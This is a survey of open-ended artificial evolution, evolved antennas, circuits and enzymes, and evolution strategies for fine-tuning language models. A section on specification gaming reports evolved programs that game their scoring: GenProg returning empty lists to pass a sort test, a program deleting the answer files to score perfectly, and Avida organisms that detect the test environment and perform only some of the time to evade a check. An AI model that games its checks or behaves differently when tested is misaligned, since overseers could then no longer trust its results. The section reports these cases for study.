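This result shows that a poor objective can stop a search, but not that novelty search makes evolution open-ended. Taylor and colleagues note that novelty search produces new behaviours because it selects for them, and only if the system can generate them. Someone also has to define how to measure the difference between two behaviours. In the maze, this measure uses only the finishing point, and the number of distinct finishing points is limited.

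MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, keeps many kinds of good solution. The designer chooses a few traits, such as a robot's height and weight, and divides their possible values into a grid. Fifty ranges for each of two traits give 2,500 cells. The program picks a stored candidate at random, mutates a copy, measures the copy's traits, and stores it if its cell is empty or holds something worse. A mediocre tall robot can therefore survive alongside an excellent short one and later give rise to something better. Cicala and colleagues found a similar benefit when solutions to easy polynomials could spread to grids with harder polynomials. But the designer fixes the traits and the ranges, so a MAP-Elites grid can fill up.

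### Problems that evolve with their solvers

POET, which Rui Wang, Lehman, Clune and Stanley introduced in 2019, generates problems as well as solutions. It pairs obstacle courses with controllers for a two-legged walking robot. When a controller does well enough, the program mutates its course and keeps new courses that are neither too easy nor too hard. It trains each controller on its own course and regularly checks whether a controller from another course would do better there.

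POET produced obstacle courses that controllers could not learn when trained on them from scratch. Some controllers learned to stand still in front of an obstacle, because falling over carried a penalty. Training on a series of courses that became steadily more like the target course also failed for the hardest targets. The controllers that succeeded had often learned useful skills on courses that did not lead directly to the target.

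Parasites in Avida similarly kept their hosts under selection to change. In both systems, however, people fixed the range of possible challenges. POET's first version could vary only a few features, such as the width of gaps and the height of steps, so it could make the courses harder but could not create a different kind of problem.

### A space of forms that grows

Hash Chemistry is a family of models designed to remove this limit. It scores patterns with a hash function, a fixed calculation that turns a pattern of any size into an apparently random number. With 1,000 types of cell, each extra cell multiplies the number of possible patterns by at least 1,000, so evolution can move on to larger patterns before it runs out of small ones.

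Similar patterns get unrelated scores, so selection has no gradient to follow. After *n* different patterns, the chance that the next one beats them all is 1/(*n* + 1), and a million patterns would produce about 14 record scores on average. The growing space guarantees that a better pattern always exists, but doesn't make it easier to find. Nevertheless, in *Non-Spatial Hash Chemistry as a Minimalistic Open-Ended Evolutionary System* (2024), the groups that copied themselves kept getting larger throughout the simulation, and their scores improved slightly. Horiguchi and Sayama (2026) add in *Hash Chemistry* that this version had little diversity and no spatial interactions.

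Their own version runs on a grid, where each connected patch of filled cells is an individual. The program picks two filled cells at random, compares the scores of their patches, and copies the winner over the loser with occasional errors. On a grid 200 cells wide, typical patches stayed at two or three cells for 20,000 steps, while the number of distinct patterns that had copied themselves kept rising. These runs are open-ended if the term is defined by novelty, but not if it requires growing complexity.

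None of ten runs on a grid 300 cells wide produced large patches, but in half the runs on a grid 320 cells wide, patches grew out of control and a single structure came to fill about 65% of the grid. This happened because the way the program chose competitors gave large patches more chances to copy themselves, whatever their scores. A patch with 1% of the filled cells took part in about 2% of contests.

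### Evolution without a fitness score

Another suggestion is that the written fitness function holds evolution back. Sharma (2026), in *Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness*, removed it from Genesis, a platform where 512 agents live among reacting chemicals. Agents with larger genomes need more energy, and offspring that need too much die. In 7 of 12 runs, evolution remained active for 10,000 generations, though with so few runs the true rate could be from about a third to four-fifths.

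Even without a score, the designer still influences evolution in Genesis. The system adjusts how harsh the conditions are to keep most agents viable. It also cuts back lineages that become too common and keeps an archive of unusual genotypes, which it reintroduces when novelty falls. Without either the adjustment or the archive, more than 90% of runs failed. The result is therefore evidence only that evolution can continue without a target when the designer builds in mechanisms to sustain it.

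Even in the successful runs, behaviour eventually stopped becoming more complex. Sharma tested whether agents could get past this limit by releasing chemicals that changed their surroundings. In a control condition, agents used the energy needed to release a chemical, but the program never added the chemical to the environment. Complexity did not grow in either condition, so changing the environment in this way was not enough.

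Replacing the genome had more effect. The new genome was a small network that generated each agent's controller, and mutations could add nodes to it. In one run of a later version, where environments also evolved, this network grew from about 52 nodes to 467. When Sharma capped it at 52, evolution stagnated after 1,200 generations. The larger network could lose 80% of its connections without performing worse. Sharma attributes this to functions being spread across the network, but many of those connections may have been useless. The evidence for growth comes from this run and four runs of the earlier network version, each lasting 5,000 generations. The earlier version also protected unusual networks by sharing fitness within species, which reintroduced some scoring.

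### Rules that cannot be predicted

A more theoretical proposal concerns undecidability, which means that no single procedure can always answer a question correctly. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that open-ended evolution requires undecidability in certain systems with infinitely many states. Roughly, a procedure that could predict every future adaptation would also provide a short description of each one, which would limit how complex adaptations could become. Computers have finitely many states, so the proof applies to them only as an idealisation.

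The group's experiments use networks of 100 on-off switches, each controlled by some of the others. They try several ways to make the rules depend on circumstances, such as switching occasionally between sets of rules, and score each run by

Ω = (1/*T*²) Σ *dₖ*

where *T* is the length of the run and each *dₖ* is the time spent in a repeating cycle multiplied by the cycle's length. Switching between rule sets scored best in sparsely connected networks whose switches all updated together. Its score fell almost to zero in networks with uneven connections and a random update order.

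These experiments provide little evidence about natural selection, because nothing in the networks reproduces or competes. The score, Ω, is also a doubtful measure of variety, because a run that stays in one cycle of 1,000 steps gets the same Ω as a run that divides its time among ten different cycles of that length. López-Díaz and colleagues describe Ω as a partial diagnostic that cannot establish whether a system is open-ended.

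### Too small and too short

Some participants in the 2015 workshop thought that researchers should assume simulations are open-ended until someone finds a reason they are not. This is reasonable because simulations are much smaller in scale than natural evolution. A long run of Geb contains billions of reproductions, far fewer than the mutations that a single kind of ocean bacterium produces in a day.

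*Maximum Individual Complexity is Indefinitely Scalable in Geb* (Channon, 2019) is the most direct test of scale. Channon varied the width of Geb's world from 10 to 80 and the maximum number of neurons per agent from 20 to 160, with 20 runs for each combination. He measured complexity as the number of different genes involved in building an agent's neural network. Raising either limit alone increased complexity only up to a point, but when both rose together, complexity continued to increase.

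This pattern rules out two uninteresting explanations. One is that agents were only accumulating useless genes, but then raising the neuron limit should have been enough. The other is that larger populations only gave more chances to observe an unusually complex agent, in which case a wider world should have been enough.

Scale was therefore part of what limited complexity in Geb, but complexity grew only with the logarithm of scale, rising by about the same amount each time the world's width and the number of neurons allowed per agent both doubled. Ten more such increases would require a world about 1,000 times as wide, with room for a million times as many agents, each allowed 1,000 times as many neurons. Channon expects this growth to be enough for more complex behaviour than artificial life has shown so far, but almost certainly too slow to approach nature's complexity in a feasible time.

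Michel, Cvjetko and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist*, studied the effects of scale in a simulation where matter flows across a grid, carrying rules that can mutate. They ran each of 40 worlds at six sizes and seven durations, making 1,680 simulations in all. The largest worlds had 36 times the area of the smallest but ended with only about four times as many distinct rules. Total evolutionary activity rose with size and duration, while activity per unit of matter and time generally fell. Some of the largest worlds formed structures bigger than an entire small world, although the researchers warn that these might break up in longer runs.

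Other experiments keep the scale fixed and change the mechanism. Dolson and colleagues describe work by Lisa Soros on Chromaria, a world of coloured circles that can reproduce only after finding a place that matches their colour. Soros removed three features one at a time: the requirement to meet some condition before reproducing, the ability of new types to create new ways of meeting it, and the circles' control over their own interactions. Evolution kept changing and producing novelty only when all three were present. In Avida, complexity levelled off without rewards for logic functions and kept rising with them, at population sizes of 500, 1,000 and 2,000.

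These experiments can show that a particular system needs a particular mechanism, but not that scale is unimportant, because a mechanism may work only in a large enough world. An apparent effect of scale can also have another cause. Horiguchi and Sayama repeated their grid experiment with opposite edges joined, so that the edge no longer cut off growing patches. Runaway growth then occurred in 29 of 30 runs, at widths from 200 to 360, which showed that small grids had prevented it only because they had edges.

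The evidence distinguishes the effects of mechanism from those of scale within individual systems, but it does not explain why simulations differ from life. A stronger test would be to find a mechanism that keeps a system producing new things when it otherwise stalls at every feasible size, even with all its limits raised together. Geb comes closest to the opposite case, since its existing mechanisms keep working as it grows. But its complexity rises so slowly that a better mechanism may be the only practical way to make it much more complex.

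## Antennas, circuits, programs and enzymes bred by engineers

An engineer can stop an evolutionary search once it finds one design that meets the specification, so the search doesn't have to keep producing new things. Since the 1990s, evolutionary algorithms have found such designs in several fields, and chemists have used the same method to improve enzymes. Calling these results "evolved" understates how much the engineers and chemists contributed.

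### An antenna for three small satellites

In March 2006 NASA launched Space Technology 5 (ST5), a mission of three satellites, each about half a metre across. They carried the first evolved antenna to enter service. The antenna had to fit inside a cylinder about 15 cm high and wide, and work at two radio frequencies. Between 40 and 80 degrees from the vertical, it had to radiate at least as strongly as an ideal antenna that radiates equally in all directions.

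In *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, Lohn, Linden and colleagues (2003) chose the antenna's general form in advance as four identical wire arms, each turned 90 degrees from the next. Their main algorithm evolved one arm and copied it three times. It mutated a tree of drawing commands rather than the arm's shape itself. One command adds a piece of wire of a given length, and three others turn the drawing direction, each about a different axis. "Turn 30 degrees, draw 1 cm" describes a complete arm, and a fork in the tree produces a fork in the wire.

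A simulator calculated each antenna's performance, and the fitness function multiplied three numbers to give a score, where lower was better. The first measured how much of the signal would bounce back where the cable meets the antenna. The second added up the shortfalls in signal strength over about 800 directions, and the third counted the directions that fell below the minimum. Because the score measured how far a design fell short, a poor antenna could improve gradually. The program also tested each design several times with small random errors in its angles and wire thickness and kept the worst score, which favoured antennas that would still work if the workshop built them slightly wrong.

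The resulting antenna met the requirements, but NASA then moved the mission to a much lower orbit, where the satellites also had to send signals almost straight up. An antenna with four symmetrical arms sends nothing in that direction, so further evolution within the original form could not have met the new requirement. Linden, Hornby and colleagues report that the team switched to a single unbranched arm, rewrote parts of the fitness function, and had a new antenna within about four weeks.

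A contractor had meanwhile designed a conventional antenna, a helix of four wires. On a model of the satellite, two helices achieved 38% efficiency, one helix with one evolved antenna achieved 80%, and two evolved antennas achieved 93%. The evolved antenna took about three person-months to design and build, compared with five for the helix. The comparison isn't quite fair to the contractor, who designed the helix for the original orbit and aimed for a strong signal near the horizon.

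The team also evolved an antenna for TDRS-C, a NASA communications satellite, in a much larger search. About 150 evolutionary runs tested up to 50,000 designs each. The best design from each run then went through up to 100,000 rounds of random changes, and the 23 best of those went through up to 100,000 more. The whole search took up to 25 million simulations. One of the 23 final designs exceeded the specification, and most of the others came close.

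### A circuit that depended on its chip

A simulator can be wrong, so Adrian Thompson at the University of Sussex tested circuits on a real chip. Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used a field-programmable gate array, a chip that a user can rewire by loading a new string of bits. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by giving a steady 5 volts for one and 0 for the other. Thompson let evolution configure a corner of 10 × 10 cells, which took 1,800 bits, and provided no clock. Each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than the tones it had to time, and many people thought the task impossible.

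The population had 50 circuits. Each circuit received five half-second bursts of each tone, and its score was the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones. In earlier experiments Thompson had checked only whether the output was above or below the threshold for a digital 1, and evolution had failed. The voltage-based score still needed calibration, because at first a circuit that just connected its input to its output scored well enough that the search got stuck on it.

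None of the first 50 circuits could do the task at all. By generation 220 the best one mostly copied its input, by generation 650 it was beginning to respond differently to the two tones, and by about generation 4,100 the last stray spikes had disappeared. Thompson ran 5,000 generations in all, which took 250,000 tests at five seconds each, or about two weeks of continuous testing. The string encoding each circuit had some 10⁵⁴² possible values.

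The final circuit needed only 32 of the 100 cells. Some of those 32 had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked worse when Thompson froze them. They may have acted through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. Digital designers follow rules that prevent such effects from mattering, but the score did not penalise circuits for using them.

As a result, the circuit depended on the conditions in which it had evolved. It worked across the 10°C range used during evolution, but made errors when Thompson heated it with a light bulb or cooled it by opening the laboratory windows. When he moved it to another corner of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, although 100 more generations restored perfect performance. *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* (Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter, 2021) reports a stronger effect in a pulse generator evolved on a modern chip.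 The generator produced no output on two other chips of the same model, and ran at a completely different frequency on a third.

Thompson proposed testing every candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures and voltages, so that only circuits that worked on all of them would score well. The antenna team included random manufacturing errors in its tests for the same purpose. In both cases the designer has to know which conditions will vary in use and include them in the test.

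Research on directly evolving chips nearly stopped soon afterwards. Whitley and colleagues mainly blame the manufacturer for discontinuing the only suitable chip, while other researchers pointed to slow tests and the difficulty of evolving larger circuits. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reports reproducing Thompson's result by evolving a tone discriminator on a current chip.

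### Programs that reproduced patented inventions

John Koza's genetic programming recombines two program trees by picking a random point in each and swapping the branches below those points. Suppose the goal is a formula that matches *x*² + 2*x* + 1, scored by its total error at *x* = 0, 1 and 2:

| Program | Formula | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| Parent A | (*x* × *x*) + 3 | 4 |
| Parent B | (2 × *x*) − 1 | 11 |
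| A, with its "3" replaced by B's "2 × *x*" | (*x* × *x*) + (2 × *x*) | 3 |
| B, with its "2 × *x*" replaced by A's "3" | 3 − 1 | 10 |

Every swap gives a formula the computer can evaluate, because any branch can replace any other. Splicing together the text of two ordinary programs would usually give something that doesn't run.

For physical designs, the tree usually contains building instructions, as it did for the ST5 antenna. A circuit might start as a single wire, which the instructions divide and fill with components. In one run, the best circuit in the first generation was a filter with a single capacitor, which blocked unwanted frequencies only slightly. The final circuit was a ladder of seven rungs, each with a capacitor and an inductor, and it infringed a patent that George Campbell received in 1917.

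Koza (2010), in *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming*, counted 76 "human-competitive" results. A result qualifies if it meets any one of eight criteria, such as matching or improving on a patented invention, meriting publication as a new scientific result, solving a problem of "indisputable difficulty", or holding its own in a contest with people or with programs that people wrote. Patents were involved in 31 of the results. Of these, 29 reproduced what an existing invention did, and two were new inventions that received a patent. The two new inventions were a set of improved rules for tuning controllers (devices that keep a machine or process at a chosen setting) and a new type of controller.

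"Human-competitive" is a looser standard than it sounds. It includes rediscovering Campbell's filter, which engineers had known for about eighty years, and a football-playing program that finished in the middle of a field of 34 human-written ones. The patent results are still good evidence that the method can find non-obvious designs. Koza's group gave its system the specifications of six recent circuit patents and six lens patents, and in each set only one evolved design infringed the original patent. The others either used the same principle in a different structure or solved the problem in a new way.

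Koza attributes much of the progress to faster computers. Between 1987 and 2002 the group used five machines, the last 13,900 times as fast as the first. The first solved only toy problems, while the last reproduced six inventions patented in 2000 and 2001. The two new inventions came from a run that used 1,000 processors for almost 29 days. However, the group also improved its methods and chose harder problems, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of speed.

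### Enzymes improved in rounds

Chemists apply the same method to real molecules. Frances Arnold shared the 2018 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work, known as directed evolution. One round has four steps:

1. The chemist takes the gene for an enzyme that already does a little of what is wanted, and copies it by a process that makes occasional errors.
2. The chemist puts the altered genes into bacteria or yeast, and each cell makes its own version of the enzyme.
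3. A test measures how well each version performs.
4. The best genes become the parents of the next round.

A round typically tests a thousand to ten thousand variants when a machine has to measure each one separately. It can test millions if the chemist can make good variants glow and sort the cells by brightness, or arrange for only cells with a working enzyme to survive. Most projects take from a few rounds to a dozen or so.

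These numbers suit a search that changes one amino acid at a time. An enzyme of 300 amino acids has 5,700 variants that differ from it by one amino acid and about 16 million that differ by two. A few thousand tests can cover many of the single changes but almost none of the pairs, so progress depends on single changes that help by themselves.

Such changes are often available. In 1993 Keqin Chen and Arnold reported a protein-cutting enzyme 256 times as efficient as the original in a solvent that nearly disables the natural version. In 1994 Willem Stemmer reported that recombining pieces of mutated genes over a few rounds raised bacteria's resistance to an antibiotic 32,000-fold, while mutation alone raised it 16-fold.

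The chemist has to supply the starting enzyme and the test, and both can be difficult to find. In 2010 Christopher Savile and colleagues described an enzyme for making the diabetes drug sitagliptin. Their starting enzyme had no measurable effect on the drug's precursor, so there was no activity for selection to improve. They first redesigned the part of the enzyme that holds the molecule, using a smaller relative of the precursor as an intermediate target, and obtained a variant with slight activity. Eleven rounds of evolution then produced an enzyme with 27 mutations that was good enough for manufacturing.

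Directed evolution thus resembles the regeneration process that Chatterjee and colleagues proposed for nature, in which each search starts close to a working gene. It also uses nature's existing machinery for turning a gene into a folded protein. Its results therefore show how well selection can adapt an existing enzyme, but they are little evidence of how hard it was to evolve the first enzymes.

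### High scores for the wrong designs

Enzyme engineers have a saying, "you get what you screen for." Selection improves whatever the test measures, which may not be what the designer wanted. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects examples of this mismatch from researchers who saw it first-hand.

When Karl Sims scored simulated creatures made of blocks on their average speed over ten seconds, tall, rigid ones evolved that simply fell over. Sims changed the simulation so that each creature had time to fall and settle before scoring began. Peter Krcah wanted block creatures that jumped, and first scored them on how high their centre of gravity rose. Some runs produced tall towers that didn't move. Krcah then scored how far the block that had started lowest got from the ground. This stopped rewarding the towers, but evolution produced a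 creature with a heavy head on a long pole, which toppled head first and swung its foot high into the air.

Tests caused a similar problem in program repair and in some of the code-evolving systems of 2026. GenProg, which evolves fixes for faulty software, scored each program by how many tests it passed. The tests for a sorting program checked only that the output was in order, and GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched files of correct answers. One program deleted the files, after which it and others in the population received perfect scores. The researchers responded by rewriting the tests and forbidding certain actions.

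The hardest case to fix came from Avida, where Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. The system tested every mutant in a separate environment and removed any that copied itself faster than its parent. Copying still sped up, because the test always used the same inputs and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they met them. When Ofria varied the inputs, organisms evolved that performed the useful calculations only some of the time, at random, so some of them passed the test and copied faster afterwards. Ofria solved the problem by measuring copying speed along each line of descent in the main environment instead of relying on a separate test.

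Lehman and colleagues suggest that a gap between the fitness score and what the engineers intended is probably the most common surprise in the field. This gap makes it unsafe to leave evolution unattended, but it is a weak argument against the method's power, since finding a loophole is a successful search. The gap can even be useful. Koza thinks the evolved circuits and lenses differed from the patented ones partly because the fitness function left out considerations that had guided the inventors. For the same reason, another evolved lens system scored twice as well as published designs and included a lens more than 20 metres thick.

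Engineers therefore need to check an evolved design with a test that was not used to select it. The ST5 team, for example, built its antenna and measured it in a test chamber before the flight.

### Why the successes are small

The successful projects have much in common:

| Design | What mutates | Test | Extent of the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDRS-C antenna | a list of sizes and spacings | simulation | up to 25 million tests |
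| Tone circuit | 1,800 bits | five seconds on a chip | 250,000 tests |
| Patented controllers | a tree of signal-processing functions | simulation | 29 days on 1,000 processors |
| Enzymes | a gene of roughly 1,000 letters | chemical measurement | thousands of variants per round |

In each case the designer could test many candidates, using a score that was close to what mattered in use and could reflect slight improvements. The encoding also made useful small changes likely. Choosing the encoding did not always take much insight. Koza points out that many groups used their field's standard notation, such as the table of glass types and curvatures that lens designers already write. But generations of human engineers had developed that notation.

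All these designs are also small. Larger ones are harder to evolve, partly because they need more generations and each test usually takes more computing. Even on OneMax, where the number of trials grows as *n* log *n*, a string ten times as long as Thompson's would take about 130 times as much computing if the computing per test grew in proportion to length. In real problems, it can grow faster than that. The ST5 team treated the satellite's surface as an infinite flat plane during evolution, because simulating the whole satellite for every candidate would have taken too long.

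Large designs are also hard to start. A random circuit with one capacitor may filter a signal slightly, but one with two capacitors and two inductors does so only if all four parts are in suitable places and have compatible values. Evolution therefore has to begin with something simple and add parts, as in Avida.

Engineers manage large designs by dividing them into parts that interact only in limited ways, so they can work on each part separately. Thompson deliberately imposed no such structure. His circuit could therefore use effects that a designer would have excluded, but it had no self-contained parts that someone could reuse in a larger circuit. Whitley and colleagues restricted the search on their modern chip. The 96 blocks they used have about 83,000 configuration bits, so they kept the search manageable by allowing connections only between neighbours and one logic operation per block.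 Restrictions like these make evolution faster but may exclude the best designs, as the four-armed form did for the ST5 antenna after the orbit changed.

### Counting only the winners

It is hard to tell from these cases how often the method works. Koza listed successes he knew about, at least 28 of them from his own group, and gave no count of failed attempts. Kannappan, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Analyzing a Decade of Human-Competitive (“HUMIE”) Winners*, studied 42 winners of an annual prize for such results, of which 22 used genetic programming and 15 used genetic algorithms. Without the losing entries, these figures show which methods were popular among winners but not which were most likely to succeed. Two of these researchers had won eight of the prizes between them, and one had served as a judge.

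The antenna papers have the same limitation. Lohn and colleagues wanted an antenna that worked, so they did not try to compare their algorithms with other search methods or collect statistics across runs. The ST5 antenna therefore can't show whether evolution was better than another automatic search using the same simulator and encoding, or how many runs failed. If Ferguson and Lalejini had presented only a correct program, readers would not have known that 997 populations never found one.

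Stories of failure are also selective. Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection, so the anecdotes show many ways evolution can exploit a faulty score, but not what share of projects run into the problem.

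## Evolution and gradient descent compared on neural networks

Most designs that engineers have evolved have at most a few thousand adjustable features, whereas a large neural network has billions. The network turns an input, such as a question, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions, and its adjustable features are numbers called parameters. An evolutionary algorithm can train a network by mutating the parameters and keeping the changes that improve the score, but AI developers nearly always use gradient descent, which gets far more information from each test.

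### What one test reveals

A mutated network's score is a single number, so it can't be used to tell which mutations helped and which did harm. Gradient descent uses the gradient, a list of how much the error would change if each parameter rose slightly. To compute the whole list, backpropagation runs the network forwards once to find the error, then works backwards once from the last layer to the first, using each layer's derivatives to calculate those of the layer before it. Leaving out the backward pass saves about two-thirds of the computing, according to *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017). Finding the full gradient therefore takes about three times as much computing as testing the network once, however many parameters it has.

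The advantage is mainly one of speed, since noisy gradient descent has as much trouble with parity functions as evolution does.

### Estimating a gradient from random mutations

Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel's method, called evolution strategies, originally compared one parent with one mutated copy, as the (1+1) algorithm does. The version that researchers now use on neural networks scores *n* mutated copies, then moves the parent a little towards the mutations that scored well and away from those that scored badly. The direction of the move is

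*ĝ* = (1/(*n*σ)) Σ *F*(θ + σε*ᵢ*) ε*ᵢ*

where θ is the list of parameters, *F* is the fitness function, each ε*ᵢ* is a list of random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and σ sets the size of the mutations.

This average approximates the gradient *g* because small mutations change the score almost linearly, so *F*(θ + σε) ≈ *F*(θ) + σ(*g*·ε). The constant *F*(θ) averages to zero once multiplied by ε, because the random numbers in ε are as often negative as positive. When *g*·ε is multiplied by ε, the square of each random number averages 1 and the product of any two different ones averages 0, which leaves *g*.

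For example, suppose the score rises by 3 for each unit of one parameter and by 1 for each unit of another, so the gradient is (3, 1). To keep the arithmetic simple, each mutation here changes both parameters by exactly one unit:

| Mutation | Change in score | Change multiplied by mutation |
|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1) | +4 | (4, 4) |
| (+1, −1) | +2 | (2, −2) |
| (−1, +1) | −2 | (2, −2) |
| (−1, −1) | −4 | (4, 4) |
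| Average | 0 | (3, 1) |

The average is exactly right because the example tries every combination. With many parameters, a program can try only a tiny sample, and the errors add up. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, split the estimate into a useful part along the gradient and an irrelevant part at right angles to it. For a linear score with *d* parameters, the irrelevant part is about √(*d*/*n*) times as long as the useful one. The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the gradient, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, is therefore about

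√(*n*/(*n* + *d*))

With a million parameters and a thousand copies, the cosine is 0.03. Raising it to 0.7 takes as many copies as there are parameters.

How much this matters depends on the fitness landscape. If the score curves equally in every direction, the best step along the estimate gains only the square of the cosine, or 0.1%, of what the best step along the gradient gains. A thousand such steps, with a million tests in all, would make roughly as much progress as one gradient step, which takes as much computation as three tests. Using more or fewer copies per step barely changes the total number of tests.

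### Games and walking robots

Salimans and colleagues tested evolution strategies on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the rewards its actions earn. Gradient descent has less of an advantage in this setting because a game gives no derivative of the reward, so gradient methods also have to estimate one from trial and error.

On 51 Atari video games, evolution strategies did better than A3C, a gradient-based method, on 23 and worse on 28. They used about three times as much game experience (a billion frames per game compared with 320 million) but about the same computation, because they skipped backpropagation. With 720 processors, training took about an hour per game, whereas the published A3C results took a day. On simulated robots, evolution strategies needed up to eight times as much experience as another gradient method on the harder walking tasks, but less on some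 of the easier ones.

The representation mattered here too. In some Atari games, randomly mutated networks tended to repeat one action whatever was on the screen, which left selection no useful variation to act on. Salimans and colleagues fixed this by rescaling the signals inside the network so that small differences on the screen had more effect.

*Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Stanley, Clune and colleagues, 2017) used a genetic algorithm, which is closer to natural selection because individual networks survive and leave mutated copies. The algorithm evolved networks with more than four million parameters. These networks played Atari games and controlled a walking humanoid about as well as networks trained by established methods. Training on one game took about four hours on a desktop computer, or one hour on 720 processor cores. Combined with novelty search, the algorithm also solved a problem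 on which methods that only maximised reward failed.

### Language models and populations of thirty

Developers first pretrain a language model, adjusting its parameters to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. They then fine-tune it to improve its performance on particular tasks, often by reinforcement learning. For a model with seven billion parameters and a population of 30, the formula gives a cosine below 0.0001, so evolution strategies should fail at both stages.

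They nevertheless work for fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (Malladi, Gao and colleagues, 2023) introduced MeZO, which tests a single random mutation in both directions at each step. It improved models of up to 66 billion parameters. On a 13-billion-parameter model, the best of three variants matched ordinary fine-tuning to within one percentage point, or beat it, on 7 of 11 tasks, and was 3 to 14 points behind on the others. MeZO took 20,000 steps compared with 625 for ordinary fine-tuning, though each step was much faster.

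Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, then used populations of 30 to fine-tune all the parameters of seven models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The task was Countdown, where a model must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. Evolution strategies beat reinforcement learning on every model. The main reinforcement learning method tested was GRPO, a standard method that generates several answers to each question and uses backpropagation to make the better ones more likely.

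Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, failed to reproduce this advantage. GRPO came out ahead in seven of their eight comparisons, mostly by three or four points. Two models appear in both groups' Countdown results:

| Model | Tested by | Evolution strategies | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Qiu and colleagues | 37.3% | 14.8% |
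| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Abdi and colleagues | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Qiu and colleagues | 16.8% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Abdi and colleagues | 15.2% | 37.6% |

The groups' results differ much more for GRPO than for evolution strategies, even though Qiu and colleagues searched for good GRPO settings for each model. The advantage originally reported for evolution strategies was therefore probably due in large part to a weak GRPO baseline.

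Later comparisons are closer. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) found evolution strategies 1.5 to 5 points ahead of GRPO on four tasks after 300 steps. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave both methods equal computing and found that which did better depended on the measure. For Llama-3.2-3B, GRPO raised the average chance that a single answer was right from 44.1% to 47.1%, while evolution strategies raised it to 45.9%. But the chance that at least one of 32 answers was right fell from 78.6% to 77.0% with GRPO and rose to 80.4% with evolution strategies. GRPO seems to concentrate on fewer ways of solving a problem. Evolution strategies slightly lowered single-answer accuracy on the largest model in the comparison.

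### Whether the models forget

The three groups found that evolution strategies moved the parameters between 40 and 1,000 times as far as GRPO did. Abdi and colleagues think such large changes damage a model's existing abilities. When they used evolution strategies, accuracy on Countdown stopped improving after about 200 steps, but accuracy on a test of common sense kept falling, eventually by about 10%. Accuracy on the common-sense test stayed stable under GRPO.

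Hoy and colleagues found a smaller drop. After training with evolution strategies on four tasks in sequence, their model's score on a general-knowledge test had fallen from 77.5% to 73.8%, while GRPO had raised it to 78.3%. On a test of following instructions, however, the score rose 2.2 points with evolution strategies and fell 1.3 points with GRPO.

Ba and colleagues found little general loss and attributed the earlier result to overfitting on a small training set. This is plausible because Abdi and colleagues used only 200 training examples. Hoy and colleagues also used 200 per task, so their result doesn't settle the question. However, it suggests stopping early, since training for 300 steps per task damaged earlier skills much more than training for 100.

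### Why thirty copies can be enough

The pessimistic calculation relied on the assumption that every direction in the landscape matters equally, which is not always true. In a simple example from Salimans and colleagues, a designer feeds the same inputs into a model twice. This doubles the number of parameters but makes the problem no harder, and evolution strategies solve it just as quickly once the designer rescales the mutations.

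Fine-tuning a pretrained model appears to involve few important directions. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) adjusted a model only along randomly chosen directions, and on one task 200 directions were enough to reach 90% of full fine-tuning's performance. Larger models tended to need fewer. Liang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning*, attribute the success of small populations to a few strongly curved directions that account for most of the improvement.

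If the other directions are nearly flat, moving along them does little harm. Dailey and colleagues calculated that a population of 30 moves a model with seven billion parameters about 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for each unit of useful movement. Hoy and colleagues confirmed that most of the movement is a random walk, whose expected length after *T* steps is α√(*dT*/*n*), where α is the step size. With their settings and four billion parameters, the formula gives 87 after 100 steps, and they measured 87.3. Ba and colleagues could undo most of the parameter changes, starting with the smallest, before performance on the task fell noticeably.

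Dailey and colleagues found that for much of the training, all 30 copies scored worse than their parent, yet the parent kept improving. In a space with so many dimensions, all the mutations have almost the same length, about 84 units here, so the curvature of the landscape lowers every copy's score by about the same amount. The differences between the scores still show which directions are better. Averaging the mutations cancels much of the irrelevant movement, so the parent moves only about 8 units. Because losses from curvature grow with the square of the distance, the parent loses about 120 times less to curvature than a copy does.

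The (1+1) algorithm would have rejected all 30 copies and left the model unchanged. Dailey and colleagues also tried applying only the best copy's mutation, shortened to the usual step size. This improved the model, but less than the average of all 30 did. These experiments are therefore better evidence for combining many scored mutations than for keeping only the fittest individual.

Smaller mutations produced some copies that were better than the parent, but training went worse. The score changes erratically over very short distances, and this noise hid the small differences between good and bad directions.

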